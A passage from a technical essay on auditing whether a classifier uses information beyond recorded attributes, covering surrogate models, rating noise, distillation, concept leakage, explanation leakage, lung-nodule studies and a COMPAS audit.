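The four-point shortfall comes entirely from the nodules with a score of 3. Most of them are benign, but the surrogate can't tell them apart from the nodules with scores of 1 and 2. Merging scores can cause a shortfall but can never raise the ceiling, because any rule that uses the two merged values can also be written with the original five. Refitting the surrogate on the original scale would test for this error. If the shortfall persists, five values may still be too few, and it would be worth measuring blur directly from the image.

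Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost information by reducing the scores to two values, and that a different threshold would have changed their results. They used two values because some scores were very rare (only 11 of the 4,252 examples had a shape rated as linear) and because readers agreed much more on two values than on five or six. If they counted plain agreement, the second reason is weaker than it looks, because merging scores of 1 and 2 turns a disagreement into an agreement without anyone having judged the nodule more accurately.

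### Surrogates that are too simple

A surrogate can have perfect ratings and still combine them incorrectly. Suppose the network calls a nodule malignant when exactly one of two attributes is present, a rule known as exclusive-or, and this rule is correct. A lookup table with four entries reproduces it perfectly. Logistic regression, a linear model that gives each attribute a weight and adds them up, does no better than chance if the four combinations are equally common, because neither attribute alone is related to the answer. Even the best choice of weights and cut-off gets only three of the four combinations right. The shortfall is therefore between 25 and 50 points, although the attributes contain everything the network uses.

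Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the models that are available to use it. Let $\mathcal V$ be a class of models, such as all logistic regressions, and let $f[A](Y)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to the true answer after seeing the attributes. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[A](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A).$$

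The first quantity is the uncertainty that remains when the best model in the class has the attributes, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the best model ignores them. The difference is the *usable information*, which equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor. In the exclusive-or example, the attributes hold one bit of usable information for a lookup table and none for logistic regression. Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

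Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, although it can't create ordinary information. This affects the surrogate test because a network's output is the result of a computation. In the exclusive-or example, the attributes determine the output, so the output adds nothing by the earlier measure, conditional mutual information. But giving logistic regression the output as a third input raises its accuracy from chance to perfect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure of usable information, which is the information in one variable that a given class of models can use beyond what another variable provides. By that measure, the network's output adds a full bit. A shortfall with a linear surrogate could therefore mean that the network has extra information, or just that it combines the attributes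 in a way that a linear model can't.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, show how large this effect can be on ordinary data. They studied LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour on similar, artificially generated cases. The surrogates had the same inputs as the models they imitated, so missing information can't explain their errors. Across five tabular datasets and three kinds of model, a variant with better sampling cut LIME's average error by 47%, and a variant that also used a piecewise-linear surrogate cut it by 65%. The second variant's error was about 32% below the first's, which is probably the best estimate of how much of the first's error came from the linear form alone.

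The obvious check is to try several surrogate classes, including at least one that can represent interactions between attributes. In principle, a larger class cannot increase $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)$, but it needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound is looser for more complex classes.

### Surrogates that fail to train

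Training may not find a perfect surrogate even when one exists within the chosen class. The best evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which researchers train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave student and teacher the same architecture, a small image classifier called ResNet-20, and the same inputs, photographs from 100 categories. A perfect student was possible, since a student with the teacher's weights would have been one. They also replaced a component that can make networks with identical weights behave differently.

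After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the images it had trained on. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, it agreed on 83.3%. Agreement on new images was about 77% after standard training. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still got stuck in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So the student had enough information and capacity to match the teacher, and the shortfall came from the optimisation. The 77% figure alone might have led someone to conclude that the teacher was using information the student didn't have.

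The problem persists in more recent studies. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students with the same architecture as their teachers never fully agreed with them, whatever the size of the dataset. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found about the same level of agreement in four teacher-student pairs, although distillation improved accuracy significantly only for the larger students. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no significant correlation on mathematical problems between a student's accuracy and how often it agreed with its teacher. This result supports Bewley's advice to judge a surrogate meant for understanding by its fidelity alone.

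How much this matters for attribute surrogates depends on the model. Stanton and colleagues also distilled a small network for recognising handwritten digits, and with several hundred thousand extra images, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on over 99% of new images. A surrogate with five yes/no inputs is easier still to fit, and fitting a lookup table can't get stuck because it only requires counting. The risk is greater when the surrogate is itself a neural network, as in Yeh and colleagues' experiments.

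A hindsight table lists the network's more common output for each combination of attributes. Its agreement with the network is the highest that any surrogate using those attributes could reach on its own training cases. A surrogate that agrees far less often is either too simple or badly trained. If its class of model could fit the table, the tester should train it for longer or restart it from different random weights.

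### Too few cases, and cases the network has seen

A surrogate trained on little data will get some combinations of attributes wrong by chance. Suppose five yes/no attributes make 32 equally common combinations, and 70% of the nodules in each combination have the same label, so no model using only these attributes can be more than 70% accurate. A lookup table that learns from one nodule per combination will be 58% accurate on new cases, on average. With three nodules per combination it reaches 61%, with eleven 67% and with twenty-five 69%. A network that had learned the more common label for every combination from a larger collection would beat the three-nodule table by almost nine points, without using any information beyond the five attributes.

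To check for a lack of data, the tester trains the surrogate on increasingly large parts of the data and plots its accuracy on held-out cases as a learning curve. If the curve is still rising at the end, lack of data explains at least part of the shortfall (the COMPAS audit discussed later includes a check on sample size). A flat curve only shows that more data won't help this surrogate with these ratings. Logistic regression on the exclusive-or rule would stay near 50% however much data was added, and the surrogate with noisy ratings would stay at 86%.

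Scoring the network on cases it has memorised also inflates the shortfall. In the rating example, the network would score 100% on those cases instead of 95%, and the shortfall would grow from 9 points to 14. Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test cases has a similar effect, though usually a smaller one. Shen and colleagues trained on half of their cases, chose settings on a quarter and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter. They argue that several earlier lung studies, which had no separate test set, probably overestimated their accuracy.

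A fidelity surrogate also benefits from training on cases that are new to the original model. Stanton and colleagues split a dataset in half, trained teachers on one half, and compared students trained on each half. The students trained on images new to the teacher agreed with it more closely on the test images but were less accurate.

### Why every test needs an assumption

These checks can show that a particular surrogate is inadequate, but they can't prove that the best one tried is good enough. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this limit is unavoidable when the attributes are continuous. The hypothesis under test is the one from the earlier proof, that the network's output and the true answer are independent once the attributes are known. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for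 every continuous distribution in which this hypothesis is true, it also detects real extra information at most 5% of the time, no matter how much there is or how many cases the tester has.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using an example in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal place of a third, plus some noise. The two look strongly related to each other and unrelated to the third, but the third accounts for their whole relationship. The equivalent in the lung test would be a network whose output depended on the thirtieth decimal place of the nodule's diameter, if malignancy depended on it too. The network would use only the diameter, but every practical surrogate would still fall short. For any test and any case of real extra information, there is a case like this one, with no extra information,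 that the test can't distinguish from it.

The result applies to attributes such as a diameter in millimetres or the graded scores from a network's attribute branches, but not to attributes with a few distinct values, because the tester can then examine each group separately, as with the four groups of nodules. Even with discrete ratings, if most groups hold a single nodule, the tester has to learn about each nodule from others that are only similar.

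That requires an assumption about how similar nodules behave. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the main kinds of assumption that make a useful test possible. The tester can assume a particular statistical model, a known distribution for one of the variables given the attributes, a restricted shape for the relationship, or a relationship that changes smoothly. Smoothness is reasonable for nodules, because tiny differences in their measurements are not expected to affect whether they are cancerous. But the assumption could fail if the radiologists' suspicion jumped at a certain diameter. A surrogate that fitted a gentle curve would miss the jump, and a network that had learned it would seem to have information beyond the attributes.

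Shah and Peters offer a test whose assumption is easier to judge. It uses two surrogates, one that predicts the true answer from the attributes, $\hat y(A)$, and one that predicts the network's output, $\hat d(A)$. The test then checks whether their leftover errors tend to go together:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\hat y(A_i)\big)\big(D_i-\hat d(A_i)\big).$$

If the network has no extra information and both surrogates are good, this average should be close to zero. The main requirement is that the product of the two surrogates' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of cases grows. Whether the test is valid again depends on how good the surrogates are, but the tester can choose the type of model that suits the data.

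He and colleagues studied a closely related family of tests and found that false alarms come mainly from poor predictions from the attributes. If the prediction errors stay the same while the test set grows, a false alarm becomes almost certain, and fitting the predictors on separate data doesn't prevent this. In one simulation, the test kept to its 5% false-alarm rate when the predictors had 1,000 training cases, but with 200 the rate rose sharply for some settings. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, warns that a regression of the wrong form can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. A tester with spare cases should probably use them to improve the surrogate before enlarging the test set.

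### Using a control network as the baseline

The surrogate's own errors never disappear completely, so it helps to measure the shortfall they produce when a network has no extra information. The tester can do this with a control network that receives only the recorded attributes, using the same kind of surrogate, the same number of cases and the same scoring as for the main network. Only the amount by which the main network's shortfall exceeds the control's is evidence of anything beyond surrogate error.

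The control's surrogate needs a noisier copy of the attributes than the control gets, or the baseline won't include the effect of rating errors. The tester can make one by randomly altering the scores at the error rate estimated from repeated ratings. In the rating example, this means flipping another 10% of the records. The control's surrogate then agrees with the control in 90% of cases, the same rate as for the main network and its surrogate, so the baseline accounts for the whole shortfall in fidelity. It accounts for only part of the shortfall in accuracy. The control is 86% accurate and its surrogate 78.8%, so the baseline is 7.2 points, compared with the main network's shortfall of 9. The remaining 1.8 points are also due to rating noise, because the control was trained on records that were already noisy. A small excess over the accuracy baseline is therefore weak evidence.

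A control that has learned a very simple rule will also set the baseline too low, since any surrogate can copy it. An alternative is to train a network with the main network's architecture on artificial images with a known diagnostic rule, like those of Gallée and colleagues, and to add simulated rating errors. Stanton and colleagues used a different control, a student trained to copy an unrelated teacher. This student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the original teacher's own student did, presumably because accurate models agree wherever they are both right. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also compares both the distilled students and other models with the teacher. The equivalent for a surrogate is to fit it to another network and measure how well it predicts the main one.

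In practice, the checks are easiest to interpret in this order:

1. Score both models on cases that neither has trained on and that nobody used to choose settings.
2. Fit several classes of surrogate and choose the best one on separate validation cases.
3. Plot its learning curve, and collect more cases if it is still rising.
4. Refit it on the finest available scale and with more ratings per case.
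5. Run the control network through the final pipeline several times, with different random splits and rating errors, to see how much the baseline varies.
6. If the main network's shortfall is clearly larger, add candidate features such as diameter and see whether it closes.

Candidate features come last because rating noise can make an irrelevant one look important. Suppose the network still uses only $S$, and the tester adds a feature that the network ignores but that agrees with $S$ in 95% of cases, with mistakes unrelated to the raters' mistakes or to the true answer. This feature is a *proxy*, meaning that it varies with $S$ closely enough to stand in for it. The surrogate now does best by following the proxy, and its accuracy rises to $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905$. The shortfall falls from 9 points to 4.5, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the network uses the added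 feature. With five ratings per case, the surrogate would already reach 94.2% without the proxy, which could then reduce the shortfall by at most 0.8 points.

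## Why a surrogate that matches does not clear the network

A *match* is a result in which the surrogate shows no shortfall. It doesn't prove that the network uses only the listed attributes, because the argument behind the test applies only to a network that beats the ceiling accuracy. A network at or below the ceiling may use only those attributes, or it may use something else without scoring any higher. Measuring fidelity as well as accuracy helps, but a surrogate can agree with a network almost perfectly even if the two work quite differently.

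### Equal accuracy on different cases

Two yes/no classifiers that are each right on 84% of cases are each wrong on 16%, and they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If $b$ is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then

$$P(\text{disagree})=(0.16-b)+(0.16-b)=0.32-2b.$$

Equal accuracy allows $b$ to be anything from 0 to 0.16. Disagreement can range from zero, if the classifiers make the same mistakes, to 32% of cases, or 320 nodules out of 1,000, if their mistakes never overlap. If the mistakes are independent, the classifiers disagree on about 27% of cases. So equal accuracy guarantees only 68% agreement here, little more than the 62.5% agreement with the network that always answering "benign" would achieve in the thousand-nodule example.

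If a surrogate and a network agree on 98% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than two percentage points. A tester who finds equal accuracy should compute fidelity next, because equally accurate models can err on different cases.

The disagreements may even prove that the network has extra information, as they did for the less accurate network that flagged 100 nodules. Suppose the surrogate is the lookup table for the thousand nodules, which is 79.5% accurate, and another network disagrees with it on 40 nodules in each of the four groups. The less common label makes up 10%, 30%, 40% and 15% of these groups, so if the disagreements had nothing to do with malignancy, the network would be right on about 38 of the 160. To match the surrogate's accuracy, it has to be right on 80. Only extra information could plausibly account for the other 42, even though the two are equally accurate.

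### A scanner mark that stands in for spiculation

High fidelity rules out widespread disagreement on the cases tested, but it doesn't rule out proxies. Suppose a network ignores the nodule and uses only a small mark that one type of scanner leaves in the corner of the image. It outputs "malignant" when the mark is present and "benign" otherwise. Of 1,000 scans, 500 show spiculated nodules. The mark appears on 490 of those scans and on 10 of the other 500, so the mark and spiculation are both present or both absent in 980 scans. A surrogate that is given only the spiculation rating will learn to output "malignant" for spiculated nodules, and its fidelity will be 98%.

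Suppose also that spiculation gives the right diagnosis in 84% of cases and that the mark says nothing more about cancer. The surrogate is then 84% accurate, and the network's accuracy is

$$0.98\times0.84+0.02\times0.16\approx0.826.$$

The network is below the ceiling and agrees with the surrogate almost everywhere. If we relied on this agreement alone, we would conclude that the network diagnoses cancer from spiculation, as a radiologist might.

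Now suppose the tester adds or removes the mark on each scan by coin flip. The network's answers become random too, and the surrogate agrees with only half of them. The network's accuracy also falls to 50%, while the surrogate is still right on 84% of nodules, because the nodules haven't changed. Reliably separating the two explanations requires an *intervention* like this, which changes the mark and holds the rest of the scan fixed.

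The original collection contains 20 scans on which the mark and spiculation do not coincide. In principle these are enough to show that the output isn't a function of spiculation, but a tester could easily dismiss 2% of cases as noise. If raters misrecord spiculation at random in 10% of cases, the surrogate's fidelity is 88.4% for this network and 90% for a network that reads spiculation. A test on 1,000 scans couldn't reliably detect that difference. If the mark coincided with spiculation on every scan, no comparison of the recorded ratings and outputs could distinguish the two networks.

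Real datasets can contain proxies of this kind. The LIDC scans came from seven academic centres and had slices 0.6 to 5 mm thick. Shen and colleagues used only scans with slices thinner than 3 mm and rescaled every cube to the same size, which probably removed some of the differences between machines. These steps don't show whether any remaining differences affected their network.

An explanation method that has all the same inputs as the model can also predict its outputs accurately while being wrong about which inputs matter. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested this on models that add up separate functions of their inputs, so that they could calculate what each part contributed to an output. They compared five explanation methods, including LIME, on house prices, credit records, reoffending data and handwritten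 digits. For each model, they ranked the explanations by how well they predicted and by how closely they matched the true contributions. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the model. One method, SHAP, closely recovered the true contributions on all four datasets, but a tester who sees only the predictions can't tell whether an explanation has done so.

### What the last few per cent can contain

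An overall fidelity of 98% doesn't show which cases make up the other 2%. Suppose a screening programme finds 1,000 nodules, of which 40 are malignant, and a network flags exactly those 40. Half of the 40 have attributes that look malignant, and a surrogate flags only those 20. Its fidelity is 98% and its accuracy is only two points below the network's, but it misses half the cancers. The 20 cancers it misses, whose attributes look harmless, may be the main reason for using the network, and the surrogate's high fidelity doesn't show how the network finds them.

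*Faithful to What?*, by Jackson Eshbaugh, reports a medical insurance experiment in which a linear surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. But no linear surrogate can predict costs better than the best linear model, so the network's entire advantage over the linear model trained directly on the costs (an $R^2$ of 0.87 against 0.78) must come from that 8%.

The surrogate's score of 0.67 on the true costs is harder to interpret. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same cases, the surrogate's unexplained share of the variation (0.33) is the direct model's share (0.22) plus the squared difference between the two fits (0.11). A linear correction to the network could then remove that 0.11 from its error, cutting its unexplained share from 0.13 to 0.02, which seems implausibly low for medical costs. So the 0.67 probably partly reflects how the surrogate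 was fitted or which cases it was scored on. The argument about the missing 8% doesn't depend on that figure.

Insurance was the only one of Eshbaugh's three datasets on which the surrogate had high fidelity. On an artificial curve, $y=x\sin x$ plus noise, the network's accuracy was 0.98, while the linear surrogate scored about zero for both fidelity and accuracy. The third dataset, on Californian house prices, shows how little fidelity reveals about accuracy. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range, then also tested it on the poorest 10% and the richest 10%.

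Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest group. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error was 38% larger than the network's, but in the richest group it was 9% smaller, because the network did much worse there. In the poorest group, fidelity fell to 0.29. These fidelities are too modest to count as matches, but they show that fidelity measured on one population may not hold on another. A hospital that relies on a surrogate checked elsewhere should measure its fidelity again on local patients.

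### Attribute scores that carry the answer

A match means even less if the attributes come from the network itself, because the network's attribute scores may contain the answer. This is a form of leakage, which means that an attribute score or explanation carries information about the answer beyond what it is supposed to describe. If $A_j$ is the true value of an attribute, $\hat A_j$ the network's score for it and $Y$ the true answer, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, in equivalent notation, as

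$$I(\hat A_j;Y)>I(A_j;Y).$$

In words, the score contains more information about the answer than the attribute does.

Most research on leakage concerns *concept bottleneck models*, networks that first predict a list of attributes and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. Neither a matching surrogate nor the accuracy test can reveal leakage in these models, although they seem ideal for explanation by attributes because they have no bypass like the one in the network built by Shen and colleagues. A surrogate that gets the same scores as the second stage, and can represent the same function, can reproduce the answer perfectly whatever the scores contain. The accuracy test fails because the output depends on the image only through the scores. The output therefore adds nothing to them, and $I(D;Y\mid\hat A)$ is zero even if they leak.

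Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much information an apparently irrelevant score can contain. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two attributes, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both attributes was always "no" and gave no information about the answer. They first trained a network to predict the attributes, without using the odd/even labels, and then trained a second network to predict the answer from the first network's two probabilities. The second network was right on 69% of new images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half the digits were odd and half even. To allow that accuracy, the two probabilities must contain at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

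The information came from small differences in the probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a higher "four" score than one that doesn't, even if both scores are far too low to classify either digit as a four. The scores therefore indicate roughly where an image lies among all the images. The "four" and "five" scores both correlated strongly with the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and position along that direction alone could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. A surrogate using these scores would predict well, and a careless reader would conclude that being a four or a five explains whether the other digits are odd.

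In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left a necessary attribute off the list. They generated three independent numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The bottleneck had scores for only the first two signs. If those signs agree, they determine the answer; otherwise it depends on the third. A predictor that has only the first two signs can therefore be at most 75% accurate, with an AUC of at most 0.875. An ordinary network trained on the true values of those two signs reached exactly this AUC, while the bottleneck model reached 0.999. The bottleneck model had been trained to optimise the attribute scores and the answer together, and each of its two scores also predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

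When the surrogate uses the true attributes, its AUC is 0.124 below the network's, which correctly shows that the network's outputs contain extra information. The surrogate matches the network when it uses the network's own scores instead. If the two tests disagree like this in practice, leakage is a likely cause, although rating errors can produce the same pattern.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that two natural remedies failed. The first added a spare score, with no label of its own, to capture whatever the listed attributes lacked. This score didn't consistently match the missing sign, and sometimes it contained information about the other two. The second trained the network to make the scores for different attributes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still depend on one another in other ways. The method also checked only one summary number per attribute, while the rest of the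 network received a set of numbers for each.

X-Caps has the same weakness, since its diagnosis layer gets each attribute vector in full, but its reader doesn't see all of it. LaLonde and colleagues checked the vectors by varying individual numbers and looking at how the redrawn nodule changed. That can show whether the numbers describe the nodule's appearance, but it doesn't measure how much information about malignancy they contain.

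In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) developed two measures of leakage. One measures extra information in the attribute scores about the answer, and the other measures extra information about other attributes. They report that both strongly predict how a model's performance changes when someone corrects its attribute scores, and do so better than earlier measures. They found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each attribute by vectors much as X-Caps does, and conclude that extra information about the answer is the main source of those models' accuracy.

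They also identify several causes of leakage: scores that can hold too much detail, an incomplete list of attributes, a final stage of the wrong form, and too little weight on predicting the attributes correctly. In one artificial example, the answer was "yes" if either of two attributes was present. When training gave the attribute errors a weight of only 0.01, the scores for the first attribute were distributed more like the answer than like the attribute. Shen's network has at least two of these risk factors. Its list of attributes is incomplete, and its attribute branches pass 64-unit layers to the diagnosis, while the reader gets only one word per attribute. It is unknown whether its branches leak.

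Leakage can be dangerous for patients. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as the tumour's grade. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may learn to encode information about the spread in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade will also change that information, and the recommendation may shift for a reason unrelated to the grade.

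Replacing scores with yes/no values removes much of the problem. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on two artificial datasets whose attributes contained no information about the answer. A bottleneck model with graded scores was still highly accurate, but with yes/no values its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. This is another reason to give the surrogate only the words the reader sees.

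But words can leak too. If a branch wrongly prints "poorly defined" mostly for malignant nodules, its mistakes carry information about the diagnosis. And with enough attributes, a surrogate may match the network well even if none of them means anything. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes/no attributes captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. This isn't leakage by the definition above, because the true values of those attributes contain the same information. But it means that a match based on a long list of attributes is weak evidence that those attributes matter. A tester can check by fitting a second surrogate to the same number of random attributes and seeing how closely it matches the network.

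### Written explanations that give the answer away

A written explanation can give away the model's answer even more easily than a score can. Researchers often judge a language model's explanation by whether it helps someone else predict the model's output. They train a second model to predict the output from the question alone, then from the question and the explanation together, and measure the gain in accuracy. This second model is a kind of surrogate that uses the explanation instead of a list of attributes. An explanation such as "the answer is the sparrow because the sparrow fits best" would produce a large gain because it states the answer, even though it gives no reason for it.

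In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They count an explanation as leaking if the second model can predict the output from the explanation alone. They then work out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two results equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the second model's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 100 lower it by 2 points. The plain average gain is 26.8 points, and the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 14. The adjustment stops the leaking majority from dominating the result, but half the weight still goes to explanations that may just repeat the answer, so it makes sense to report the two gains separately. A leaking explanation can still be informative. For example,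 "It is the only animal on the list that can fly" may give away the answer because it is a good reason.

Even a large gain from non-leaking explanations shows only that they help to predict the output. The lung network that reads the scanner mark could print "the nodule is spiculated" beside every malignant diagnosis where that was true. The sentence would help a reader predict the network's output, but it would give a false account of how the network reached the diagnosis. All these failures can happen by accident, but a model's owner can also deliberately make a surrogate show no sign of a problem. Carmichael and Scheirer cite several studies showing that explanation methods of this kind can be fooled.

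### Radiologists' ratings against the lung network

Elton's accuracy criterion can be applied to published results on LIDC. Hancock and Magnan (2016), in *Lung nodule malignancy classification using only radiologist-quantified image features*, predicted malignancy without the images. They used the radiologists' ratings and, in a second version, added the nodule's diameter and volume as estimated from the radiologists' outlines. They also calculated that an ideal classifier could reach at most 90.17% accuracy from the ratings. Mehta, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs*, later compared ratings and images in a single study.

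| Study | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Image | 84.2% | 0.856 |
| Hancock and Magnan | Ratings | 85.74% | 0.932 |
| Hancock and Magnan | Ratings, diameter and volume | 88.08% | 0.949 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Ratings | not given | 0.934 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Image | not given | 0.789 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Ratings and image | not given | 0.865 |

Using ratings alone, Hancock and Magnan's classifier is 1.5 points more accurate than Shen's network, and its AUC is 0.076 higher. The computed ceiling is about six points above the network. The criterion therefore does not flag the network, even though its diagnosis layer receives image features directly. The comparison would have come out the same whether that connection carried a great deal of information beyond the attributes or none. Even if the two classifiers had been scored on the same nodules,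 they could have had these accuracies and still disagreed on up to about 30% of the nodules.

The two studies also differ in ways that probably all favour the ratings. Hancock and Magnan found that the four most predictive ratings were spiculation, lobulation, subtlety and calcification. Shen and colleagues left out spiculation and lobulation, so their network doesn't output them. A surrogate for that network should use only the network's five attributes, reduced to the same two values, and might well be less accurate than the network.

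The studies also selected cases differently. Shen and colleagues counted nodules of indeterminate suspicion, a score of 3 out of 5, as benign. Mehta and colleagues left these nodules out of their main comparison and say they followed Hancock and Magnan in doing so. These nodules made up 37.4% of Mehta's data. They were the cases the readers found hardest to call, so leaving them out should make the remaining set easier to classify.

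The third difference is that the ratings may leak information about the malignancy label to a classifier, because the same readers provided both. A network given only the image can't use this leak. Mehta and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason the ratings did so much better than the images in their study. They used the same collection and selection rule throughout, which removes the first two differences but not this one.

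In their results, adding image features to the ratings lowered the AUC from 0.934 to 0.865. Extra inputs can never lower the best achievable score, so the combined classifier must have used the image features poorly. These features came from a network trained on the same training cases, so they may have looked more reliable in training than they were on new nodules. When an image model performs this far below its potential, its failure to beat the ratings is weak evidence about what information it uses.

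A fairer test would use the same nodules and attributes for both models, and would measure fidelity as well as accuracy. It could also take the attribute ratings from one radiologist and the malignancy label from another, which is possible in LIDC for nodules that several radiologists marked. This would stop one radiologist's suspicion from affecting both, although radiologists might still share biases. Laboratory diagnoses would be a better label, but Mehta and colleagues found only 96 patients with both a laboratory result and a suspicion score. With one nodule per patient, an accuracy of 84% would have a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

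## A worked audit: the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The US company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the exact formula secret. COMPAS isn't a neural network, but outsiders face the same problem with it: they can see the scores and some facts about the people scored, but not the steps in between. Two groups of researchers have built surrogates of COMPAS to work out those steps, and they disagree about the role of race.

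### What the data contained

The US news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 scored before trial. Each person had a score from 1 to 10 for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. The journalists matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found a matching error rate of 3.75%. Their main regression covers 6,172 defendants, of whom 2,809 (46%) reoffended.

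The data include each person's age, sex, race, number of earlier offences and current charge, but not the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe told the journalists the formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but withheld the calculations. The questionnaire has 137 items, most of which don't affect the risk score. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) puts the number of inputs to the risk score at six.

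Some of those inputs are subscales that each combine several questionnaire items. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the company's documentation to count how many of these items they could reconstruct from ProPublica's data and extra probation records.

| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
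| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |
| Vocational/educational | Both | 0 of 12 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |

For the general score, 22 of the 26 items are missing. COMPAS is therefore a good test of any method that is supposed to detect missing inputs, because we can check the results against the documentation.

### Two models of the same form

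Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou didn't know which inputs COMPAS used when they audited it in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fitted two surrogates to ProPublica's data. The *mimic model* predicts the COMPAS score, and the *outcome model* predicts whether the person actually reoffended. Both have the additive form

$$z=c+\sum_{j} f_j(v_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(v_j,v_k),$$

where $v_j$ is a feature such as age and $f_j$ is a curve showing how much each value of that feature adds to the prediction. The curves can take almost any shape, because the method builds them from many small decision trees. The last sum, which is optional, covers pairs of features that act together. For the mimic model $z$ is simply the predicted score, and for the outcome model it is the log-odds of reoffending.

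Since the contributions add up, a tester can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher at some value, the score assigns more risk to that value than the reoffending data support. This comparison requires both targets to be on comparable scales. For one of the scores that Tan and colleagues studied, the relationship with outcomes was almost flat below 350 points and steep above, so they first transformed the score to make the relationship linear. COMPAS didn't need this step. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference between curves. The intervals apply to one value at a time, so a few differences across a whole age curve could still be due to chance.

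### Scores whose inputs were known

Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One estimates the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, 1 if the sight or sound of criminal activity was a further reason, and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothing. They applied this score to 126,457 stops from 2012, with 40 recorded features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero.

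The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The published data have 16 features, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the eight unused features, which include race and sex, but not for the eight used ones. The outcome model did use the features that the score leaves out, so the mimic had distinguished the features the score used from others that also helped predict shootings.

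Both results are encouraging, but each dataset contained every input to the score. A mimic is unlikely to rely on a proxy when the real input is available. With COMPAS, most of the inputs are missing, and the mimic may use race or age as proxies for them. A harder check would be to delete one of the eight features that the Chicago score uses from the data and see whether the curve for race stays flat.

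### How well the models fitted COMPAS

Tan and colleagues also tried simpler and more complex model classes. The first row of the table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

| | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic's error, in points on the 1–10 scale | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
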